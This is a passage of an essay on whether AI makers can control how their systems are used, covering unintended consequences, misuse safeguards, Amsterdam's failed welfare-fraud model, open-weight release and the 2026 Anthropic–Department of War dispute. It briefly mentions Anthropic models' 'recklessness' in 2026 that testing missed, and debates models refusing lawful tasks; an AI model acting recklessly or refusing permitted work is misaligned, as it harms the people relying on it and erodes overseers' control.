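One program that failed the tracking condition learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The violence score in the earlier example has a similar fault. If the police moved half their patrols from the east of the city to the west, the scores would eventually change even if the amount of violence in each area stayed the same.

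Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for using it, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons don't always single out one action. A hiring program might choose between a candidate with more experience and one with better references, when neither is better overall. Either choice would fit the employer's reasons equally well, so something else has to decide, and the employer may never learn what.

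More important for makers, someone else can meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so they regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. Human control therefore does not assure makers that a weapon will be used for the purpose they built it for.

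### Three reasons control runs out

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) is the classic account of why actions have effects nobody planned. People may know too little, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects, or feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes.

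Merton's list includes both effects that nobody could have foreseen and effects that people failed to look for, so it doesn't show that makers can't control such effects. A company that rushes to release a homework chatbot before the school year, without testing it on children, can't call the results unforeseeable.

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended effects: a lack of care, ignorance that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented, and indeterminacy, which means that the effect depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as a future user's choice. Only the last two limit what a careful maker can do. He thinks AI systems are especially prone to both because they keep changing after their makers have finished designing them.

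Even a foreseeable effect can become uncontrollable if the machine works faster than the people watching it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but pointed out that the machine may have finished its task before they understand it.

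To stop a machine in time, its owner needs to know when to stop it as well as how. Wiener compares an owner without that information to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his legs. He also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

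The damage a machine does before anyone steps in is roughly the number of errors it makes per minute multiplied by the delay in minutes. If an AI agent wrongly refuses 20 benefit claims a minute and its supervisor notices after three hours, it has already wrongly refused 3,600 claims. An agent working at a tenth of the speed would have wrongly refused 360.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's draughts-playing program, replied to Wiener in the same journal a few months later. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from them (*Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). Samuel may be right about where the intentions come from, but the machine in the bottle factory had only its owner's intention and still ruined him.

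A stronger objection to Wiener's argument is that makers can choose a machine's speed. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to catch up with the computers. Similarly, the makers of the benefits agent could have it stop after every 100 refusals until a supervisor has looked at a sample. Honest claimants would then wait longer, and a company may be unwilling to slow down if its rivals don't.

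David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology tends to be easy to change when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

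Collingridge gave up on better prediction and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Croy objects that this advice depends on the predictions Collingridge thinks nobody can make. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a carmaker in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog couldn't have known how much to spend on watching for it. Croy thinks knowledge usually grows gradually, so developers should at least include some easily corrected designs among those they pursue.

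History also counts against the most extreme version of the dilemma, that control always comes too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine gives off smoke. Late control can work too. US deaths from coal-fired power station pollution fell from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as the rules tightened.

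According to the same article, control is harder when a risk depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions fairly well, so the good record of pollution control is only modestly encouraging.

### What makers can do about use

A maker can first decide what the system is able to produce. For example, a map company can leave out the addresses of women's refuges so that a violent husband can't look one up, but then a woman who needs a refuge tonight can't either and has to ring a helpline. The omission also doesn't stop a husband from following her there. Such limits no longer apply once someone acts on the output that remains, as government agents did with the nine-digit numbers from Finch's Machine.

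Such limits suit narrow systems best. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's many uses share no single purpose, so rules for the model itself tend to be broad but shallow. A developer who removed all information about poisons from a model would also deny it to a parent whose child had just swallowed something.

Training a model to refuse some requests is more flexible. The model can tell the parent what to do and still decline to help someone who says he wants to poison a neighbour. But it can only judge a user's purpose from what the conversation shows. A man who asks for help working out when a colleague gets home may be planning a surprise party, or he may be stalking her. Refusing such requests denies help to many people with harmless reasons, while answering them will occasionally help a stalker.

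A model that refuses certain requests may stop doing so once other people modify it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can weaken its safeguards. The company can also accidentally make the model more dangerous by improving an ability that has both good and bad uses. The original developer can't foresee every modification, and the company making one may not know the model well enough to notice the risk. The developer could restrict what others can change, but a hospital might then be unable to adapt the model to its work.

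Terms of use can cover purposes that a model cannot detect. A developer can forbid customers to use its model to spy on employees' private lives, and can cut off any customer it catches doing so. This may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter a fraudster using a false name. Broad terms also burden honest customers. A ban on medical advice, for example, might prevent a charity from building a tool that tells people when to see a doctor. Some customers are also more powerful than the developer, which is partly why Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US military over permitted uses was so difficult.

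A developer can also limit access to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and monitor how they use the model. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. But serious misuse is rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 100 million users are planning a serious crime, and a monitoring program flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are planning a crime and about 100,000 who are not.

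Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users is planning a crime, so the company can't fairly ban them all. If its staff read the conversations first, they will mostly be reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Screening users before giving them access can also exclude legitimate ones, because a small firm or a researcher in a poor country may find it hard to prove that they can be trusted. Neither monitoring nor screening controls what a user does with an answer after copying it down.

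As a last resort, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, ending all new use, good and bad, in an afternoon. In the first week, this would inconvenience a few enthusiasts. Three years later, as Collingridge would expect, a clinic may rely on the model to schedule appointments, and withdrawing it would cause some patients to miss treatment. Withdrawal also can't recover money that fraudsters have already stolen with the model's help.

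### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam had more control than most makers, because the city developed its own welfare-fraud model, decided how to use it and could stop at any time. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the project in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

The program, Smart Check, scored benefit applications to show which needed closer investigation. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city knew about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and tried hard to avoid repeating it. The developers gave the program 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates,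 which opposed the whole project.

In tests on old cases, the first version wrongly flagged applicants from a migrant background more often than others. Leaving out nationality hadn't solved the problem, presumably because other facts about a person carry some of the same information. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the difference largely disappeared.

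Between April and July 2023, the city tried the program on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the program wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the program that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

The three-month pilot was small, so chance may explain some of the reversal. But even though the city controlled the data, the model and the staff, it could not rely on a correction that had worked on old cases to work on new ones. This is strong evidence that makers cannot guarantee fair results by following good practice.

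The pilot is also a good example of Collingridge's advice. The city found the problem within months, and because it had kept its caseworkers, nobody lost their benefits when the program stopped. The council of benefit recipients could fairly reply that the city might have saved the money by listening to them earlier. Stopping the program also didn't make the system fair, since caseworkers can be biased too.

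### Publishing a model's weights

The makers of an open-weight model give up most of the control that Amsterdam kept. Once a company publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. The company can't monitor or withdraw those copies, and it has to find out who is breaking its licence before it can enforce it. But publishing the parameters also lets a hospital use the model without sending patients' records to another company, and lets independent researchers study how the model works.

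A company that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to do most of its work to limit misuse beforehand. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and this cuts the model's score on a test of hacking ability from 90% to 80%. The published model would still score far higher than the developer's previous model, which scored 30%.

The removal doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the model still scores 50 percentage points higher than its predecessor, compared with 60 without the removal, so attackers get five sixths of the improvement.

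A test score doesn't measure how much real harm a model would help someone do, or how much help security staff lose when its makers remove skills that the staff also use to protect their employers.

The developer also can't be sure the lower score will last, since others may improve the abilities it tried to limit. Williams and colleagues think the danger from these changes may be greater when a model is highly capable or its weights are public. If the developer later concludes that 80% was too high, it can't recall this model, though it can train the next one differently.

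### Designing a way back

Van de Poel assumes that makers won't foresee everything. He proposes that they design a system not only for values such as safety but also for what he calls meta-values, which govern how the system may change over time. One meta-value is reversibility. For example, a learning system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one if it develops badly. People would also need to monitor and understand the changes to know which version to restore and how to prevent the same problem from recurring.

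He wants makers to build these requirements in as rules that the system can't alter. He doesn't include fairness or the avoidance of harm among them, because what counts as fair or harmful varies more with the situation and may change. This division is sensible, because a city that permanently built its present idea of fairness into its software could make it harder for a later government to correct a mistake.

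Van de Poel thinks it would be a mistake to instead give machines moral reasoning so that they can keep themselves within limits. He argues that nobody is close to building such a machine, and that more complicated control systems often bring more surprises. The first reason has weakened since 2023 because language models can now reason about moral conflicts quite well, but the second is as strong as before. A maker who relied on a model's judgement would also still need a way to correct the model when that judgement was wrong.

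Any system that lets people intervene also lets them misuse it. Van de Poel accepts this, and he would keep the safety switch that makes people hold a chainsaw with both hands. In other cases he thinks the risk of misuse is worth taking, partly because future users may have different values from the designers. Croy's question about cost also applies here. Storing old versions of a program is cheap, but keeping enough trained caseworkers to take over from it costs much more. A city has to decide how many to keep before it knows whether it will need them.

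Anyone who dislikes a new version of an open-weight model can go back to an old copy without asking the maker, but the maker can't force users to go back.

Restoring an old version doesn't undo what the newer one has done, and van de Poel doesn't claim otherwise. In the earlier example, an AI agent gradually moved the probation service's visits from the west of the city to the east. The service could reload the original version in a few minutes. But the extra arrests in the east would still be in the service's records, and if the agent went on learning from them, it would start shifting visits east again.

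## Who has the authority to set limits on use

A maker may have the power to limit what people do with a machine without having the right to, or the right without the power. A phone company could cut off every customer who supports a party its owner dislikes, but few people would think it was entitled to. A landlord is entitled to forbid smoking in a flat but can't see whether the tenant obeys.

A developer whose only control is its terms of use is in much the same position as the landlord. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, when the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that it drop two of its limits on use.

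### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses targets and attacks them by itself. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms, because it could neither see how the defence department used the model nor shut it down. The department still gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

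That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

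Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On March 4, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

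### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of the laws.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government had dropped its claim that the company could access models already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to the contractors, but wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

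On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, however good the motive. Anthropic can't change a model the department already has, but the department will need newer ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

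Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion or deceit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her view that Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a company that rents out software and can cut off customers who don't pay could also count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading.

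The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, since Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the judges disagree about why the government acted. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin relied on Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance" and on the government's continued interest in working with it.

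The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone didn't provoke the department. It explains the February 27 orders less well, because a customer who only wants different terms doesn't usually tell other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. But the appeals court was reviewing a narrower measure, which bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

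On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

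### The two arguments

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. The department's case against them runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain them. Nobody elected the supplier.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes part of the decision away from those officials.
3. If a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, soldiers may die.
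4. So the department should not depend on a supplier that keeps such limits.

The case for the supplier also has three premises:

1. A company may decline to take part in something it considers wrong or unsafe, even if it is legal.
2. A developer usually knows better than its customers where its model fails.
3. Some uses may be legal only because they were impractical when lawmakers wrote the law.
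4. So a supplier may put limits in its contracts, and a government that dislikes them should buy from someone else without punishing it.

The two conclusions are compatible, because the department can refuse to buy and Anthropic can refuse to sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system on which the military relies. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

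### Refusals in an emergency

The evidence that Claude might fail soldiers is thin. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In early 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

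Neither incident involved a model refusing an order in battle. A defender of the department can fairly answer that waiting for a refusal would be reckless, and that no test can cover every request a commander might make. Both points apply to any language model, including one whose maker sets no limits, and are reasons to test every model and keep a backup. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in what it had said it would not permit, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends mainly on the second premise, about who decides.

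### Two limits with different grounds

Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons mainly by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough. A limit justified that way should lapse if the model improves. It also depends on both how often the model errs and how many errors are acceptable, and the developer is well placed to judge only the first. Suppose a model wrongly identifies one civilian lorry in 200 as a military target. Anthropic may be the best judge of that figure, but it can't say whether it is acceptable when the alternative is a missile landing on a crowded base. If Jeffrey was right about the polio vaccine, the developer should supply the probability and leave officials to weigh the harms.

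That seems to favour the department, but the people in the lorries are likely to be foreigners. They can't vote out an official who cares too little about their lives, so the department's first premise offers them very little protection. Leaving the decision to officials also doesn't oblige Anthropic to help carry it out.

The limit on surveillance has a different justification and becomes more important as models improve. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, and an analyst needs two hours to reconstruct one person's week. A thousand analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, could do this for a million people a year. If a model can do it for ten cents a person, the agency could cover 260 million adults for $26 million. The law is the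 same in both cases, but the cost of labour used to limit how many people an agency could track.

The department could answer that Congress should change the law, and that a private contract is a poor substitute. A contract binds only one supplier, and OpenAI's deal shows how quickly the department could turn to another. This is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should do the work the department wants until Congress passes one, especially since a government that watches its critics closely may become harder to vote out.

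### When the limits are unwelcome

People tend to judge a supplier's right to set limits by whether they like the limits. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships. He said agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Someone who supports Ukraine and admires Anthropic's refusal has to explain what Musk did wrong, because the supplier's first premise justifies his refusal just as well.

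Ukraine's forces already depended on Starlink, had no comparable substitute, and had reportedly assumed that the service worked near Crimea. A refusal in those conditions plausibly comes close to a veto over an operation, whereas a limit stated in advance to a buyer with other choices does not. By this test, Anthropic's position was fairly strong, because it had stated its two limits from the start and Hegseth himself told the company that the department had many other vendors.

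Two points count against Anthropic. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on the military's classified networks, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove them, so it couldn't switch suppliers quickly. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have given executives a say during an operation, which is much harder to defend than a fixed limit. Lin, however, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

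A similar example tests the department's argument. Suppose a company sells a model to the Department of Justice but forbids investigators to use it against armed militias, because its owner sympathises with them. Most people would want the government to stop buying from that company, and the argument supports that decision. But on the majority's reading of the 2018 law, officials could also declare the company a national security risk. The next administration could then do the same to a supplier that refused to help it monitor peaceful protesters.

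Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief to the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to this label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Ending the contract would protect the government from the militia's friend without letting it use the label against anyone else whose safeguards it dislikes.

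### Europe's ban on some predictions of crime

A law can limit what every supplier and user does. The EU's AI Act forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The ban has applied since February 2025, and regulators can fine a company that breaks it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

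The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use a system to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, software could help them assess a suspect whose fingerprints they found at a burglary. If a system predicts a person's risk of offending from more than profiling, the Act generally treats it as high-risk, so its maker and users have duties such as human oversight. The ban also doesn't cover predictions that aren't about individuals, such as a customs agency's forecast of where smugglers will hide drugs.

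The Los Angeles software described earlier would therefore probably be legal in Europe, because it picked out places rather than people. A European police force that flagged a driver like Kyle Olson only because of patterns in his bank records would probably break the law. The violence score is harder to classify because it combines age and address, which are typical material for profiling, with earlier convictions. A conviction is a verifiable fact about an old crime, but lawyers could argue about whether it is linked closely enough to a future one.

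European lawmakers' stated reason for the ban is that authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. The ban would therefore apply even to a program as accurate as Finch's Machine, and lawmakers didn't have to foresee which predictions would be wrong. They only had to recognise a kind of use that is wrong whatever its results. It is reasonable to assume they can do this for one well-known practice, but that helps less with general-purpose models, because lawmakers can't ban a use that nobody has thought of yet.

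### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in when the government would act, and so in what they assume about who can foresee harm.

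Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. It relies on officials to recognise a dangerous model from evaluators' reports. This suits a technology that changes quickly, since a standard written in 2024 might test for the wrong dangers. But companies would find it harder to know in advance what they had to do, and an official who wanted to block a rival's or critic's model could more easily find a reason.

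Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This assumes that testers can find the important dangers before the public uses the model. They can find some, such as a model's skill at hacking, but Anthropic's tests didn't predict its models' recklessness in 2026, and a test can't reveal what a billion users will later decide to do. A model could also pass every test and then become dangerous in combination with tools that didn't exist when it was tested.

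The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, depends less on a single forecast. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems during development. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which gives companies a reason to look for dangers the evaluators have missed. And it would let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. But most of these measures would not start for 18 months, during which companies could release several generations of models.

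Congress could settle much of a dispute like Anthropic's by deciding what surveillance of Americans an agency may carry out with AI and when a person must approve an attack. The department's first premise supports a role for Congress, since voters elect Congress as well as the president. A power to block dangerous models would not settle such a dispute, because both sides wanted the military to use the model and disagreed about two of its uses. The EU's AI Act wouldn't settle it either, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
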